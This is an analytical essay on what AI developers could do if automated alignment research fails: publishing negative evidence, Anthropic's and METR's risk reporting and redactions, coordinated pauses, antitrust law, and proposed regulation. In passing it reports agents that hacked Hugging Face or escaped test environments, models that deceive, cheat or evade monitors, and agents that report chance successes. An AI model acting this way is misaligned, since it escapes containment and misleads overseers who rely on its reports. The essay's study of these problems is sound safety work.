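The less famous cases are better precedents. In April Anthropic found that it could no longer check its training environments properly and froze changes to them until it had rebuilt the checking process. In July OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff after its tests had missed some failures. Both companies responded to weaknesses in their own methods before a public scandal forced them to. But neither company had to sacrifice much, and neither had to give up its next generation of models.

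A developer that pauses because its agents' alignment research has failed would need enough people who still understood that research to decide which studies to discard, who would redo them, and whether the agents could help without repeating their mistakes. None of these cases had such a group, and the developer would have to keep its members in practice before the pause began. During a security pause, by contrast, a developer can hand more alignment work to its agents, because their research isn't what has failed.

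Anthropic's January review will be a better test than any pause so far. Security and alignment may improve at different speeds, so the company could find by then that it has protected the model's weights well but made little progress on alignment. Extending the delay for that reason alone would be the first clear case of a leading developer holding back a model because its alignment research had fallen short.

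## Publishing evidence that the plan is not working

A fallback plan should include publishing negative evidence, meaning findings that alignment methods do not work or that risk is higher than hoped. A pause by one company slows only that company. If it paused because its alignment research had failed, its rivals may be relying on the same methods, and they can respond only if they know about the failure. Governments also need this evidence when deciding whether to regulate, as do outside researchers, who might find the fault or a way around it.

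A developer that finds alignment intractable may be the first to know, because its staff use new models before the public does and have the training records, the agents' logs and the results of failed experiments. Publishing also sets a company back less than a long pause would, and the company can do it even when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation.

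Publishing evidence that the plan is not working doesn't stop the plan by itself, because somebody else has to believe the evidence and be able to act on it. But publishing data can help even with errors that staff haven't noticed, because an outsider may find them.

### Anthropic's pledge of 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorted possible futures by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is possible, but enough focused work can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so they must not build one.

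Anthropic wrote that in a pessimistic scenario, its role would be to provide "as much evidence as possible" that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and "to sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the outlook were slightly better, Anthropic might instead help direct everyone's efforts into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

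Publishing this evidence is a clear action, but its trigger is vague. Anthropic was pursuing better techniques for making AI safe and better ways of measuring how safe it is. If the techniques failed, that would be a "key indicator" that the problem is insoluble, and the measurements would let Anthropic convince others. Automated alignment research could undermine this plan because the same agents would work on both the techniques and the measurements. If their tests were as unreliable as their techniques, Anthropic could be unable to show convincingly that the techniques had failed.

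Anthropic didn't say how many techniques would have to fail, or by when. It warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be "sudden and hard to spot", and that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Good results on today's models are therefore compatible with both scenarios. Anthropic concluded that it should assume the scenario might be pessimistic until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. That puts the burden of proof in the right place, but nobody can tell whether a company has met it without knowing what evidence the company would accept as sufficient.

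None of Anthropic's main later documents appears to fill this gap. In its current policy, Anthropic writes that it can't yet give highly specific detail on which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. Its August 2026 Risk Report comes closer, because there Anthropic breaks its case on misalignment into eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely, which Anthropic supports partly with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to go wrong. A reader can infer what would weaken this claim, such as auditors no longer being able to find misalignment that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. But the eight claims are about models Anthropic already has, and they don't specify how much would have to go wrong before the company concluded that alignment itself was out of reach.

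A trend would be more informative than any single failure. Suppose a training method removes 90% of deceptive answers in one generation of models, 75% in the next and 50% in the one after, despite more work by people and agents each time. Any one of these results could be a temporary setback, but together they suggest that the method will be of little use when it matters most. A developer could promise to publish such figures for its main methods with every new model, whether they improved or worsened. It could then warn others without first having to conclude that the world was in a pessimistic scenario.

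### Who decides what the public sees

Anthropic has several regular channels through which bad news about alignment could come out.

| Channel | What it covers | When | Who decides what to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Report | The overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones | Every three to six months | Anthropic, whose chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report |
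| System card | Tests of a particular model | With a model's release | Anthropic |
| Outside review | Whether a Risk Report's reasoning and redactions are sound | Required only in some cases | The reviewer, within confidentiality rules, though Anthropic had wider rights over METR's recent reviews |
| Staff reporting | Possible breaches of Anthropic's policy | At any time | Anthropic |
| Safety roadmap | Whether Anthropic has met its public goals | As it meets or misses them | Anthropic, which also sets and grades the goals |

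Anthropic promises in its policy that its Risk Reports will be candid, and that it will admit when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. It may redact material to obey the law, to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full version, which is a useful safeguard because any of them could object that the public version was misleading.

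The timetable is weaker. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a finding made the day after that date might not be published for about seven months, when the next report is due. Anthropic must publish within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. That rule probably wouldn't apply if the company discovered that an alignment method didn't work, or that its reviewers were missing half the errors in agents' studies, because neither discovery is about a new model.

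System cards can contain more recent numbers, but these mostly cover released models. Mowshowitz notes that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported an acceleration in Anthropic's progress of 1.5 times or more, and one for a Haiku model reported about 1.7. METR's estimate rose to about 1.9 because it included recent unreleased models. Anyone following the system cards would have seen a slower trend than Anthropic's staff could.

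Under the policy's formal process, reviewers judge whether the redactions were justified and can publish anything except confidential details, including complaints about Anthropic. METR worked under different terms this autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and their conclusions didn't change. Still, a favourable review is less reassuring when the company could have blocked an unfavourable one. METR partly addresses this by opening its reviews with a statement of whether the company removed anything important, but if the company vetoed a review, that statement might not be published either.

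Risk reports can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions that METR noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

Reviewers can also catch plain mistakes. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" in its February report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR published its reviews of both versions so that readers could compare them.

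Anthropic's employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell its board and "may" tell the public. A researcher who believes an alignment method has failed might have no breach to report, but they could speak out instead, since Anthropic promises that its non-disparagement agreements won't prevent staff from raising safety concerns. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct. Employees who published unreleased results to support such a warning might still break a confidentiality agreement.

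The safety roadmap could be the best place to publish negative evidence, because a missed goal means the company failed a test it defined in advance. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. But it retired its alignment goal in October and has had no ambitious alignment goal since.

### How Anthropic reported its own acceleration

The best-documented case of a developer publishing unwelcome evidence is about the speed of research. That speed affects how long people have to check the alignment research before the next model arrives, though it is a separate question from whether alignment works.

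In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling in the pace of progress would meet its threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

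The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's later estimate, from benchmark scores, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models of 15 July had not crossed the threshold, so the public statement may well have been true. But it was too firm, because it told readers "not yet" when the staff who wrote it thought "possibly". Anthropic could have avoided this by publishing its estimate with a range and a probability, such as a 40% chance that it had already crossed the threshold.

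METR had much better access for its broader assessment in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, who held around 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR took no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. The team didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and its members didn't all agree that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

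Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, forecasts for future models and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was able to publish a table of the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers could at least see where the gaps were. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

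That argument has some merit. In 2023 Anthropic promised to provide evidence of danger, but it also said it generally didn't publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field. These aims conflict here because evidence that AI is accelerating research also partly shows how to accelerate it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and he backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Officials could then read the full evidence without using it to build a rival model, but independent researchers still couldn't check it.

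An argument over the causes of the acceleration shows what outsiders lose. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, using a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

In this model, AI that does the work of additional researchers achieves less if there isn't enough computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli reasons that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research computing as AI made its staff more productive, so part of the acceleration came from the extra computing. How large a part matters for policy, because a larger role for computing strengthens the case for regulating it. Anthropic's records could largely settle the question, but Tadepalli has to infer the answer from the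 company's incentives.

The gap most relevant to automated alignment was a dropped check, not a redaction. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion. This isn't evidence that Anthropic was neglecting safety. But the percentage of computing power that went to safety would have helped outsiders judge whether it was, and would hardly have helped a rival build better models.

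### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which meant describing its risks to investors. Its account changed quickly.

| Date (2026) | Document | Position on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk Report | Faster because of AI, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | First securities filing | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
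| 2 November | Amended filing | Anthropic had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's two documents | Progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, and the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic didn't consider that this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain |
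| 10 November | Second amended filing | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expected progress |

The last two entries can both be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Acting on a forecast is sensible, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a trend. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it had seen. Cotra, who hadn't seen the unredacted report either, thought the progress already observed was enough to cross the threshold.

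Anthropic put this determination in a document for investors. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Few of the AI researchers and government officials who could act on such a warning read the second amendment to a prospectus. METR's findings reached a wider audience. An Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary was easy to understand, but it left out the wide uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

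Little visibly changed as a result. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Its policy lists what the company itself plans to do at the threshold, including ambitious security projects, records of all critical development work and systematic alignment assessments. It also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold. But Anthropic based its determination on future models, and had said the day before that its newest model wasn't past the threshold. It could therefore argue that the review requirement doesn't yet apply to any of its models. The delay to pretraining later that month may have had little to do with the threshold, since Amodei gave other reasons for it.

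### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

A company has reasons to keep quiet if its alignment research fails. Customers might go elsewhere, and investors might pay less for its shares. If a model later caused harm, the victims' lawyers could use the published finding to show that the company had known about the danger. Reviewers face some of the same pressure. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

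The risk of helping rivals is a weaker excuse for withholding evidence of alignment failures than for withholding evidence about research speed. A paper reporting that a method fails to make a model honest helps rivals mainly by keeping them from relying on that method, which is desirable. But some alignment methods also make models more capable, and a description of how a model evaded its monitors could help an attacker. In those cases, a developer could publish how often the method failed and share the details only with auditors or government officials.

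Selling shares can also encourage disclosure, because investors can sue a company that hid a serious risk from them. Within a week, Anthropic went from warning in its filings that it might miss an acceleration to admitting that it had missed one. But lawyers write such warnings partly to protect the company, so the warnings tend to list every conceivable risk and include very little data.

Companies that want others to slow down have another reason to publish, because they need to persuade people that the danger is serious. Anthropic's August report suggests that such openness is possible. It raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revealed that the company hadn't run its bioweapon filters on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with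 its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of these conversations at 133 million. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical about these reports at first, but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much alarming information that it didn't have to. His new view is conditional on the company not leaving out the worst.

That proviso is hard for an outsider to check. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that neither of the two risk ratings that Anthropic raised went above "low". Anthropic also kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. The gap in the filters was embarrassing, but it had ended four months before the report came out, and a company can more easily admit a mistake it has fixed than a problem it doesn't know how to fix.

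### Admissions and failed tests

Developers have been more willing to admit that alignment is unsolved than to publish tests in which their own methods failed. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted this in writing, and Coxon and Hubinger went further. Such statements deserve attention because these people know the research well and might find it easier to say nothing. A politician may also find a blunt warning more persuasive than a table of results.

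But an admission gives other researchers nothing to test, and a company can make one without changing its plans. Pachocki treats the lack of a solution as a reason to do more automated alignment research. Warnings that AI is dangerous also imply that it is powerful, which may be good for business. Coxon added that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". A company would be unlikely to be suspected of marketing if it reported that its main method for detecting deception had stopped working.

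A failed test is useful to others if the developer publishes the method, the models it used, and the expected and actual results. A rival can then repeat the test on its own models, and a regulator can ask every other developer to do the same. Anthropic has published some results like this on a small scale, such as Wen and colleagues' unsuccessful trial of an agent's method in the company's training systems.

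Leaving failures unpublished also distorts the evidence that remains. Suppose a method doesn't work, but each test of it has a 5% chance of making it look as though it does. If 20 teams test it, the chance that at least one gets a false success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If teams publish only their successes, other developers will probably read about a promising method without learning of the failures. Automated research makes this worse because agents can run hundreds of tests cheaply and, as several experiments have found, tend to report the ones that succeeded by chance.

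Medical researchers register trials before they begin, which makes it harder to leave bad results unpublished. AI developers could do something similar for the tests that matter most to their safety assessments. A developer might register that by 1 March it will test a method on its next model, and that it expects the method to remove at least 80% of deceptive answers. If the method removed only 30%, the developer would have to publish that figure or leave a visible gap in the register. It could still withhold sensitive details, but outsiders would know about the test and could ask what happened.

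## Changing policy and slowing down together

A developer that publishes evidence that its alignment research has failed can hope that others will act on it. The most useful response would be a joint slowdown, in which several developers, or the governments that regulate them, hold back more capable AI until someone finds a better way to align it.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) names three things that keep AI development safe: progress on safety, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back when safety requires it. If automated alignment research fails, developers lose the progress on safety and may also lose the ability to judge risk, because agents help with that too. They would then have to rely on holding capabilities back.

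### Why a company might not want to stop alone

Karnofsky doubts that a company pausing alone would achieve much. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that if the leading companies paused now, the ones behind them would catch up and companies would take more risks. A company with a lead can more easily take burdensome precautions such as delays. Experts similarly say in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that bind everyone at the same time.

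Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would rather race whatever its rivals did. A deal would then hold only if someone could punish companies that broke it. But a company that expected racing to end in catastrophe would rather slow down if the others did too, so it would mainly need proof that they had. Convincing evidence that alignment research had failed could therefore make a deal easier, because more companies would expect racing to end in catastrophe.

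Unlike a lone pause, a joint slowdown requires companies to agree on what would trigger it and to be able to check that their rivals have slowed down. They also need legal permission to make the deal and some way to penalize anyone who breaks it.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for developers to pause together. Evaluators test each model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and other developers pause work on similar models once they are told. The developers study the dangerous capability, add safeguards, and resume only once they reach agreed safety thresholds. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

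The planted-error condition could also trigger this scheme. If one company's reviewers failed the test, every company using similar agents would have to test its own reviewers, and any company whose reviewers failed would hold back its next model.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They warned that capabilities might soon advance too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone.

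The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thinks this helped attract support, because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The number later reached 1,324, according to Willison. The signatories included Amodei, Leike and several of Anthropic's co-founders, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. SpaceX's AI division was conspicuously absent.

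In an early count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic employees had signed, as had 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These figures probably understate support among researchers, because the employee totals come from LinkedIn and include staff who don't work on AI models.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, welcomed the statement but thought it played down the danger. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. Another commentator, Tim Fist, pointed out that the signatories hadn't specified what form a slowdown should take. So many people probably signed only because the statement left out both points.

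The statement also doesn't specify what should trigger a slowdown. In its endorsement, OpenAI suggested a trigger based on speed, writing that the world might need to slow down if AI development accelerated too much. It had come closer to a trigger based on alignment in June, when it called for an international body able to slow development so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports. A Google DeepMind employee who signed as Xerxes came closest, writing that people can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters, and that they need the option of a joint slowdown until they can. This condition depends on the state of alignment research, but it comes from one employee's comment and doesn't commit anyone to act on it.

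### Whether companies may agree to slow down

The main legal obstacle in the United States is antitrust law, which is meant to keep companies competing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they ordinarily treat some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the benefits.

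Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that a court might treat an agreement to pause as a limit on output. The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause, and Felstead examines the four versions that Alaga and Schuett describe.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, if the companies really have no agreement |
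| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause when a model fails its tests | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each company promises the same auditor to pause if its own model or a rival's fails | Uncertain, though a court might agree to weigh the benefits |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

Private plaintiffs can bring these cases as well as governments. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the companies had made an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*,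 reports that they also cited the July statement as an early sign of coordination.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This matches Felstead's analysis, in which the first and last versions in the table are the safest. The plaintiffs' difficulty will be showing that an agreement existed, because courts have held that competitors don't break this law merely by tacitly following one another. But even a weak suit could discourage companies from discussing a slowdown, since Felstead thinks the mere possibility of legal action may deter them.

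Amodei had anticipated the problem in the essay, where he asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. He also wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for discussions of safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

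A developer whose alignment research has failed doesn't need a waiver to publish the finding. If each rival then decides for itself how to respond, its decision resembles voluntary pausing, which carries little legal risk. An agreement among developers to hold back the next generation of models is riskier unless the government requires it.

### Powers to force a slowdown

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would give the US government this kind of power, though none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding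 federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards a joint slowdown. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI progress continued at double its ordinary rate, those 18 months would bring three years of ordinary progress.

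The US government has already held back models without such a law. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials acted because of what the models could do, and there were few public rules for these decisions. A government can therefore stop a release quickly, but a slowdown in automated research would also have to cover models that companies use only internally.

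Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month, over agents that had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, it could also cover much automated alignment research.

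As reported, the state of alignment research does not trigger any of these powers. A regulator might be able to argue that any highly capable model is dangerous if nobody can align it, but the regulator would first have to learn that the research had failed. The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act could help it find out. Congress could also write the link between research and regulation into a bill that requires developers to run planted-error tests and lets the regulator limit capability growth at any company that fails them.

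### What a worldwide halt would take

Laws in one country don't bind developers elsewhere. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at MIRI draft an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The draft gives a good idea of how much verification and enforcement a halt would need.

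The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Several models were already slightly over the upper limit in 2025. To check compliance, governments would track AI chips from the factory and find the ones already sold. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and possibly stronger measures.

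Limiting computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After three years, a developer would need only a 27th as much:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

The agreement would therefore also restrict research that makes AI more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The authors think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

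The plan may already be harder to carry out than when they wrote it. Their draft focuses on training because they wanted to stop before anyone had built AI that could substantially automate AI research. After that point, they write, governments would also have to control how people use existing models. METR found that AI now accounts for much of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, which suggests that developers are close to that point or have already passed it.

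The draft does include a condition about alignment research, but it applies to resuming development. It suggests that governments might lift the halt once the field had solved alignment problems successfully for years and experts agreed on methods for aligning superintelligence. Resuming would also require strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to do the development. These are among the clearest conditions for resuming in any slowdown proposal, and a company could use the first two in its own fallback plan. It would still need to decide how many years and how much agreement were enough.

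### Alexander's two plans

People who want AI companies to be more careful disagree about whether to prepare mainly for a global pause. "Against SURA", an October 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, divides the possibilities into Plan A, which includes all plans that work towards a global pause, and Plan C, which covers what to do without one.

Under Plan C, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, companies that take alignment seriously build as large a lead as they can over those that don't. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They then release it "at the last possible moment" before the less careful companies overtake them.

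Alexander uses SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for the view that a careful company or country should stop even if its rivals continue, and that its employees should quit. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the objection in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. A global pause would be best, but it probably won't happen, and many good futures come about through Plan C. If the careful companies had already stopped or lost their most worried staff, Plan C would no longer be available.

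Alexander's order of preference is closer to his critics' than the argument suggests. In a reply to Buterin, quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree on a pause.

### Replies from people who would stop first

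Mowshowitz accepts that Plan C matters because a global pause may never come, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But many actions help both plans. For example, if employees resign publicly because their company's alignment research isn't working, they may persuade governments to act and also push the remaining companies to spend more on alignment. Mowshowitz admits that Plan C could be damaged if every careful person left.

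In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) objects that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. In a stronger version, a leading company would stop training more capable models and move the staff to alignment and products. It would invite others to join and resume training if they didn't. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams without first negotiating a definition with its rivals.

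This limits how much a company loses by stopping and gives rivals a reason to respond. It also avoids relying on promises to pause once others do, which require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions. Irving thinks companies rarely do that. Anthropic's current commitments have this problem because they depend on what it knows about competitors. The weakness in Irving's version is that a company that stopped because its alignment research had failed would restart with the same research and a smaller lead if no rivals stopped too.

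Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds. A company following the plan reasons that powerful AI is dangerous, that it is more trustworthy than its rivals, and that it should therefore build the AI first. Any company or country can reason this way, including ones that are wrong about their own trustworthiness, and if they all do, they all race. Buterin holds this view with only medium confidence, and Alexander could reply that the race is already happening and that refusing to take part won't end it. Still, Buterin's argument explains why a rival would have little reason to trust a company that planned to sprint ahead at the end.

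In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) reached more agreement. They exchanged statements in private and revised them in response to each other until both were ready to publish, and each persuaded the other on many points. A short AI-written summary, Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), gives the main ones. cousin_it appears to be the one who calls activism for a slowdown undervalued and compares it to the campaign for safer cars, which Ralph Nader led without ever working on car technology. The other author says that the value of money or effort depends on the particular project.

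The exchange also raises the possibility that some alignment research might do harm by hiding signs of misalignment that would otherwise have frightened people into being careful. But waiting for those signs and then doing the alignment work at the last minute would be extremely dangerous. According to Barlark, the authors end by recommending work on alignment, on a slowdown, and on better ways to choose between them. One author gives top priority to finding out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. That would help with either of Alexander's plans, since a company could learn early whether its alignment research was likely to keep working.

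### What people would do with the time

Amodei gives the most hopeful answer in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two, used for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

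That is a good argument if automated alignment research is sound but has fallen behind capabilities. The extra time would do little good if the same agents kept making the same mistakes, which is also a problem with OpenAI's promise to withhold scaling.

The most obvious alternative is more research by people, who during a pause would have far better models to experiment on than earlier researchers had. This partly answers *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), which argues that alignment research went badly before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and relied mostly on theory and philosophical argument. The same article argues that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, which is a stronger objection to a halt that restricts research. For example, a better method for training a model to follow instructions might help with alignment and make the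 model more useful.

Human research would also be slow. If agents had been expected to do ten years of work in one year, a halt might have to last ten years for humans to do the same work. A developer would need to train many new researchers, who would have to practise without relying on the agents whose judgement was in doubt.

Formal methods could reduce the need for trust. In formal verification, someone writes a precise specification and proves mathematically that a system meets it. A simple program can check every step of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an untrustworthy AI wrote it. AI is now very good at proofs. Buterin writes that it went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The specification is harder, because nobody can yet define mathematically what it means for an AI to pursue what people intend. In the near term, formal methods would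 be more useful for narrower claims, such as a proof that software for isolating an AI gives it no way to reach the internet.

Carlsmith's list of alternatives to automation also includes making people better at the research. Better training or drugs might be available soon but would probably help only a little. Genetic methods might help more, but the children would need a couple of decades to grow up. A slowdown of a year or two would therefore do little for this approach, while a halt lasting decades might make it worthwhile.

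If none of these worked, governments could keep the ban in place. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that can last for decades if necessary, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They acknowledge that a halt would give up some benefits of AI, burden industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think racing would create a greater risk of such abuse.

A long ban might also be hard to end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that progress depends on investment momentum, and that a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little funding or progress. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) argues that a permanent stop is unlikely, because people won't forget a technology that could do so much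 good. Grace seems closer to the truth about whether a ban would last forever, but a collapse in investment could still delay a restart by years. That delay would be a serious loss if a false alarm had triggered the halt, but if alignment had really failed, restarting quickly would be dangerous anyway.

### Why the last-moment plan is not a fallback

The pause in Plan C would last only as long as the leading companies' advantage over everyone else. They would almost certainly have to use AI agents to solve alignment in that time, so the pause is unlikely to work as a fallback if automated alignment fails.

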